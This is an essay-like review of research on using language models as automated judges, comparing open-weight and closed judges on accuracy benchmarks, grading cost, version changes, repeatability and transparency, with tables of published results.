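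The table shows four of the tests. In JudgeBench, the judge picks the better of two answers to a hard reasoning question, and a correct choice counts only if the judge makes it again when the two answers are swapped, so guessing gets 25%. When2Call covers the use of software tools, and ProcessBench covers errors in mathematical steps. In VerifyBench-Hard, the judge checks an answer against a reference answer. The two gpt-oss models are general-purpose models from OpenAI whose weights anyone can download.

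| Judge | JudgeBench | When2Call | ProcessBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-8B | 55.7 | 80.3 | 63.5 | 78.4 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 85.1 |
| gpt-oss-20B, untuned | 59.4 | 61.3 | 73.9 | 83.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, untuned | 70.3 | 70.0 | 83.5 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 75.8 | 84.6 | 90.5 |

FARE-20B was trained from gpt-oss-20B and beat it in all four tests, so specialised training can still be worthwhile with a newer base model. It matched GPT-5 at finding errors in mathematics but scored 20 points lower on JudgeBench. Selene Mini scored 21.1% on JudgeBench, which is below chance, even though its biases on BiGGen Bench had looked very similar to GPT-4.1's. Evidently, a model that judges ordinary chat answers well may still judge hard reasoning badly.

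The gap between open judges and GPT-5 was also much smaller when the judge had a reference answer. For gpt-oss-120B, it was about 15 points on JudgeBench, which provides no reference, and 2 points on VerifyBench-Hard, which does. The tests differ in other ways, but this fits Kim's argument that a weaker model can grade well if it has the solution.

### Large open models against closed ones

As late as 2025, some researchers found closed models clearly better than open ones. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, devised a test of whether a model can replace human graders. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 examples. The researcher then checks whether the model's labels are as good as a randomly chosen person's, for example by being as close to the majority view.

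Calderon and colleagues applied this to six models and ten datasets, covering many kinds of labelling besides grading chatbots. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 consistently outperformed the open models, which included Mistral-v3 and Llama-3.1. However, Llama-3.1 models vary widely in quality. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 67.0% and the 405-billion-parameter version 84.5%.

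The test is also useful to anyone who follows Kim's advice. A laboratory with its own rubric could have three people grade 50 answers to find out whether an open judge is good enough for that rubric, regardless of the judge's results on public benchmarks.

By October 2026, the closed models' lead had disappeared on at least one task. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared five open-weight and five closed models as judges of whether 600 answers to very difficult questions were correct. The judges were given the verified answer to each question. The open models averaged 97.1% accuracy and the closed ones 95.9%. The most accurate was gpt-oss-120B at 97.9%, followed by Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B, two open models from Chinese companies, and then GPT-5.5 at 97.0%.

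These percentages are slightly circular, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted a verdict as correct when at least 90% of their judge set-ups agreed on it. They decided the remaining 47 cases by hand. In those cases, gpt-oss-120B was right 81% of the time, GPT-5.5 64% and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 34%. Gemini accepted too many wrong answers, possibly because another Gemini model had written them. The closed group also included cheaper models such as Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the study does not show that open judges match the best closed ones.

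A newer or more powerful model isn't always a better judge, either. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), six models graded translations of ordinary sentences into a formal logic, and experts checked a sample. The newest proprietary models agreed least with the experts because they were too strict, and a Llama model agreed most. This is only one narrow task, but it is another reason to test a judge on the task it will be used for.

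### Rubrics and newer general models

The closest thing to a direct test of rubric-following is *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which the judge gets an instruction, an answer and one written criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. The criteria come from existing benchmarks, and people wrote or checked all of them. Pan and colleagues split the 3,486 decisions into an easier and a harder set according to how much a group of strong judges disagreed on them.

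Guessing would score 50%. On the easier set, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 65%, while GPT-4o scored 84% and gpt-oss-120B scored 90%. Small models have improved quickly. Qwen3-8B, a later model of about the same size as the first two, scored 82%. On the harder set, gpt-oss-120B scored 76%, compared with 72% for GPT-5.1 and 56% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 did best at 85%, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 83%.

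The result for o3 is probably too high, because Pan and colleagues used o3 as one of the two models that set the correct labels for the harder set. When people checked 160 labels from across the benchmark, they agreed with 85%, so small differences near the top mean little. The benchmark also tests yes-or-no requirements, which are simpler than Kim's five-level rubrics, and the published results don't include Prometheus. Still, GPT-4o, a common judge for this kind of work, did barely better than guessing on the difficult cases, and a large open model would have been the better choice.

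A detailed rubric doesn't necessarily make a weak judge accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B a rubric describing five score bands from 0 to 100. Both models and nine people graded the same 300 answers from GPT-2, a very small, old model. The people agreed closely with one another, but their average scores correlated at only 0.275 with Llama's and 0.340 with Qwen's. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. It gave exactly the same score three times in a row for 97% of the answers, so its grades were consistent even though most were wrong. Tiwari did not test a closed judge on these answers, which may have been unusually hard to grade.

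With stronger models, more detailed instructions do change the grades. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten models rate how toxic sentences were on several scales, and compared the ratings with people's. The average rating for a set of sentences was off by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale with a minimal prompt, and by 0.12 with a long prompt that described the points on the scale and gave examples. The extra detail made almost no difference when the models rated how positive or negative a sentence was, which people agree on more.

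In the test of correct and incorrect answers, the long prompt made nine of the ten models stricter but not more accurate overall. With the minimal prompt, 81% of the judges' mistakes were wrong answers they accepted, compared with 52% with the long one. A longer rubric will therefore probably change a current model's grades, but it is worth comparing some of them with human grades to see whether they have improved.

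## Cost, version changes and transparency in practice

Researchers had been grading with GPT-4 for about seven months when Kim and colleagues published their objections in October 2023. Researchers can now check each objection against three years of prices, model retirements and repeated tests.

### The price of 16,000 grades

Kim and colleagues estimate a bill of $2,000 for grading four models, each in four sizes, on 1,000 test items. That is 16,000 grades at 12.5 cents each. In 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens (words or parts of words) for input to GPT-4 and $60 per million for output. Suppose the question, answer, rubric and reference answer total 1,000 tokens and the judge writes 200 tokens of feedback. Each grade then costs 4.2 cents, and the whole job costs $672. But the team sampled their judges' scores three times in their main tests, which would raise the total to $2,016.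 Their estimate therefore looks fair for that method but high for grading each answer once.

Prices have fallen a lot since then. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) recorded what 13 hosted judges cost for the same 120 decisions in September 2026. The table scales some of their figures to 16,000 decisions. The judges gave only a verdict and probabilities, so the last column adds the listed price of 200 tokens of written feedback per decision.

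| Judge | Weights | 16,000 verdicts | With written feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | $195 | $355 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $97 | $161 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | open | $48–80 | $61–93 |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | $31 | $57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed | $8 | $18 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | closed | $6 | $11 |
| gpt-oss-120B | open | $4–7 | $6–9 |

The most expensive closed judge now costs about half as much as GPT-4 did for a similar amount of text, and GPT-4.1 mini costs less than a fiftieth as much. Most universities could afford $11, or even $355. Open weights don't guarantee a low price. Qwen3.8 27B cost more than GPT-4.1, probably because it wrote more reasoning before each verdict and the hosting company charged for it.

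Cost still matters for very large jobs. The organisers of a contest in extracting job skills from text, described in *Grading the Unannotated* (2026), needed roughly 4.6 million yes-or-no decisions. They ran an open Qwen model on a single small Nvidia machine. At the rates Li and colleagues measured, GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $56,000 and GPT-4.1 mini about $1,800, though the organisers' questions may have been shorter and therefore cheaper. A developer who regrades every version of a model during training could also need this many decisions.

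*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested whether small, cheap judges are good enough, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. They gave nearly the same scores as the strongest models when they had a rubric with an answer key, and the answer key mattered most. This is close to what Kim expected of reference answers, although 24 questions is a small test.

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), most of the cheap judges, including gpt-oss-120B, came close to the strongest closed models at deciding which of 200 proofs should pass, and they cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much. But their scores had rank correlations with human scores of only 0.62 to 0.68, compared with just over 0.70 for Claude Opus and Gemini. This weakness is relevant to Kim's judges because they also give scores, from 1 to 5.

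### Paying for a stronger judge only in doubtful cases

A laboratory can have a cheap judge grade everything, then pay a stronger one to regrade the cases where the cheap judge was unsure. Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and two of the fine-tuned open judges they had criticised, JudgeLM and Auto-J. They measured uncertainty by how widely a judge spread its probability over possible next tokens:

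uncertainty = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

T is the number of tokens the judge wrote, and pₜ(v) is the probability it gave to token v at step t. If the judge is nearly certain of every token, the result is close to zero. The researchers subtracted the same quantity for the untuned base model to isolate the effect of the judge's training. They sent the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4.

When combined with GPT-4, JudgeLM's average score across four tests rose from 69.7 to 77.5 and Auto-J's from 69.1 to 77.2, compared with 78.9 for GPT-4 alone. The API bill was half that of using GPT-4 alone. The method suits open judges because it needs the probability of every possible next token, which companies usually don't provide in full.

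Li and colleagues tested a similar scheme with JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. JEV cost 4.4 cents per 1,000 judgments, or 0.36% of GPT-6's fee. Both were 92.5% accurate on RewardBench, but on the hard reasoning questions in JudgeBench, JEV's accuracy was 78.6% and GPT-6's was 93.1%.

The researchers therefore accepted JEV's verdict only if it gave that verdict a probability of at least 0.9, averaged over both orders of the answers. GPT-6 decided the rest. On 1,610 new pairs, GPT-6 decided 31.5%, and the combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets, with stricter thresholds, GPT-6 decided 74% of the pairs, and the combination was exactly as accurate as GPT-6 alone but saved only a quarter of the fee.

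JEV is also a closed model, so using it addresses only the objection about cost. But open models of the same kind appeared while the study was under way. Li and colleagues tested 21 of them, and six were about as accurate as JEV. One of the best, Perplexity's Decider, typically took 84 milliseconds per judgment on one H100 graphics processor. At that speed, 16,000 judgments take 22 minutes and would cost just over a dollar if the processor rents for $3 an hour.

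These combinations save money but may not improve the grades much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared JEV and the Decider with three of the cheaper general-purpose models, using answers that people had also graded. The general models cost 16 to 357 times as much. They also repeated more than 85% of the most confident mistakes that JEV and the Decider made, so they were of limited use for correcting those mistakes. No combination beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

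Kim and colleagues wanted evaluators to write feedback so that users could see the reason for a score, but neither JEV nor the Decider does this. A laboratory that sends a third of its cases to GPT-6 also still depends on a closed judge for the hardest ones.

### Version changes and withdrawals

Kim and colleagues cited *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, a 2023 study by Pozzobon and others of the toxicity-scoring service Perspective API, which its owner frequently retrained. Pozzobon's team found that the distribution of scores had changed significantly, and that testing the same language models at different times led to different conclusions.

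GPT-4's grades also changed between versions. Kim and colleagues measured how closely three versions of GPT-4 matched the scores of the June 2023 version.

| Compared with June 2023 scores | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 version, grading again | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |
| March 2023 version | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| "Recent" version | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.832 |

The June version didn't match itself perfectly, so some of the difference between March and June is random. If the March version was as consistent as the June one, dividing the second row by the first removes most of that randomness. The results are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.94, where 1 would mean the update had no effect on how GPT-4 ranked the answers. So the update changed the grades, but far less than replacing GPT-4 with Prometheus would have. Correlation can't show whether GPT-4 also became stricter. The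 "recent" version was probably still the June one, since its figures are almost identical.

Later models show similar changes. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, judge answers from the same ten models. The two judges ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Ayyagari, who works at Google, had planned the same comparison for two versions of Gemini Pro, but Google withdrew the older one from its cloud platform during the study.

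The judge can change even within one study. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 graded sixteen models and Opus 4.8 graded four others. The researchers had other judges, one of them open, regrade 100 answers and found 89% to 94% agreement. This makes a large effect from the switch unlikely, but the switch could still account for a difference of a few points between two models.

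Dated versions avoid this until companies retire them. In October 2026, Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, could still use the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, and those 18 months are long enough for most projects. But OpenAI announced in September 2025 that in March 2026 it would shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the November 2023 version that Huang and colleagues had used.

Researchers also have to use the dated model names. Rao and Callison-Burch used undated names for their general-purpose judges. Li and colleagues did the same for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, though they used dated names for OpenAI's older models.

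### Running the same judge twice

Keeping the same weights prevents version changes but not random variation, as the consistency tests of Prometheus 2 showed. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Kim and colleagues ran the first Prometheus at a temperature of 1.0 to compare pairs of answers. When the model gave both answers the same score, they sampled again until one scored higher, so another laboratory using the same weights could get a different winner.

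Closed judges can give different verdicts on the same input even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose the most probable token. Yorke had the dated version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, then repeated the test without changing anything. The outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point out of 100, because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Even so, one of the models placed 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 on a leaderboard in three identical runs, because several models near it had almost the same score.

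How much verdicts vary between runs depends on the judge. In Ayyagari's tests, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts 0.13% of the time on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts differed 5% to 10% of the time. A likely cause is that companies process many users' requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences in the calculations can depend on which requests share a batch, though Ayyagari did not test this.

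Open judges' scores vary too. For *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, gpt-oss-120B graded three models' answers five times at temperature 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score all five times, and the models' overall scores barely changed. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the temperature of an open Qwen judge altered its agreement with the correct labels by at most 0.6 percentage points, while rewording the prompt could change agreement by more than 5 points.

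Li and colleagues compared open and closed judges by repeating requests up to 96 times per judge. The ten closed judges changed their verdict 16 times out of 960 (1.7%). Three open models accessed through a hosting company did so 20 times out of 268 (7.5%), and two open Qwen models on the team's own hardware did so once in 192 (0.5%). The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the local models ran at temperature zero without extended reasoning. But the results suggest that renting an open model doesn't make grades more repeatable, and that the benefit comes from running it oneself, with control over the settings and hardware.

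This variation is usually small enough to ignore when comparing two models' average grades. It matters more when a developer uses individual grades, for instance to decide which answers to train on. In that case, a judge with open weights needs repeated runs just as a closed one does.

### What outsiders can inspect

Kim's objection to secrecy has held up well, though some of the evidence for it reflects poorly on Prometheus. Huang and colleagues' DeBERTa experiment and the M-Prometheus team's comparison of base models both relied on the published Prometheus training data, and nobody outside OpenAI could run either experiment on GPT-4.

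JEV has the same problem. Li and colleagues note that its size, training method and data are secret, so they can describe its behaviour but can't explain it or rule out that JEV saw the test questions during training. Rao and Callison-Burch chose the Decider partly because Perplexity discloses its weights, base model and training data.

Prometheus is only partly transparent, even though its fine-tuning data is public. If GPT-4 gave high marks to a certain style when it wrote the examples, Prometheus probably learned to do the same. Researchers can search the 100,000 published examples for such a preference and remove the ones that show it, but they can't find out why GPT-4 had it. Meta never published the training data for Llama 2, the base model of the first Prometheus, so outsiders can't check whether that data included the test questions.

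The objection that proprietary judges may not be neutral is weaker than the objection that outsiders can't inspect them. Most of the open models that researchers now use as judges also come from companies whose products compete with the models being graded, including OpenAI, which released gpt-oss. A company could build a preference for its own products into a model before releasing it, but it can't add one to a copy that someone has already downloaded, and outsiders can test that copy for as long as they like.

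### Which judges researchers use

Kim's team kept using closed models. Three of the five judges on BiGGen Bench were closed, and Claude wrote the new training examples for M-Prometheus. Kim's recent publications also include a paper on using reasoning models as evaluators, which Li and colleagues cite for the finding that judges do better on hard cases when they use more computation on each decision. The extra computation makes each grade more expensive, which offsets some of the savings from lower prices.

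Open judges are now an ordinary choice in other groups' work. *Grading the Unannotated* used Qwen throughout and added Gemma, an open Google model, as a second judge for the most subjective decisions. *ListQA* used gpt-oss-120B. These papers are too few to show what share of researchers have switched, but the open judges they use are general-purpose models rather than Prometheus. Rao and Callison-Burch mention both Prometheus judges as earlier work but don't test either.

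Closed judges remain common too. Arena-Hard, the benchmark that Yorke studied, officially uses Gemini 2.5 and offers GPT-4.1 as the alternative. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each judged every case, and GPT-6 Astra settled their disagreements. The researchers did not set a temperature or a random seed. Another team could repeat the grading only while all four models remained available.
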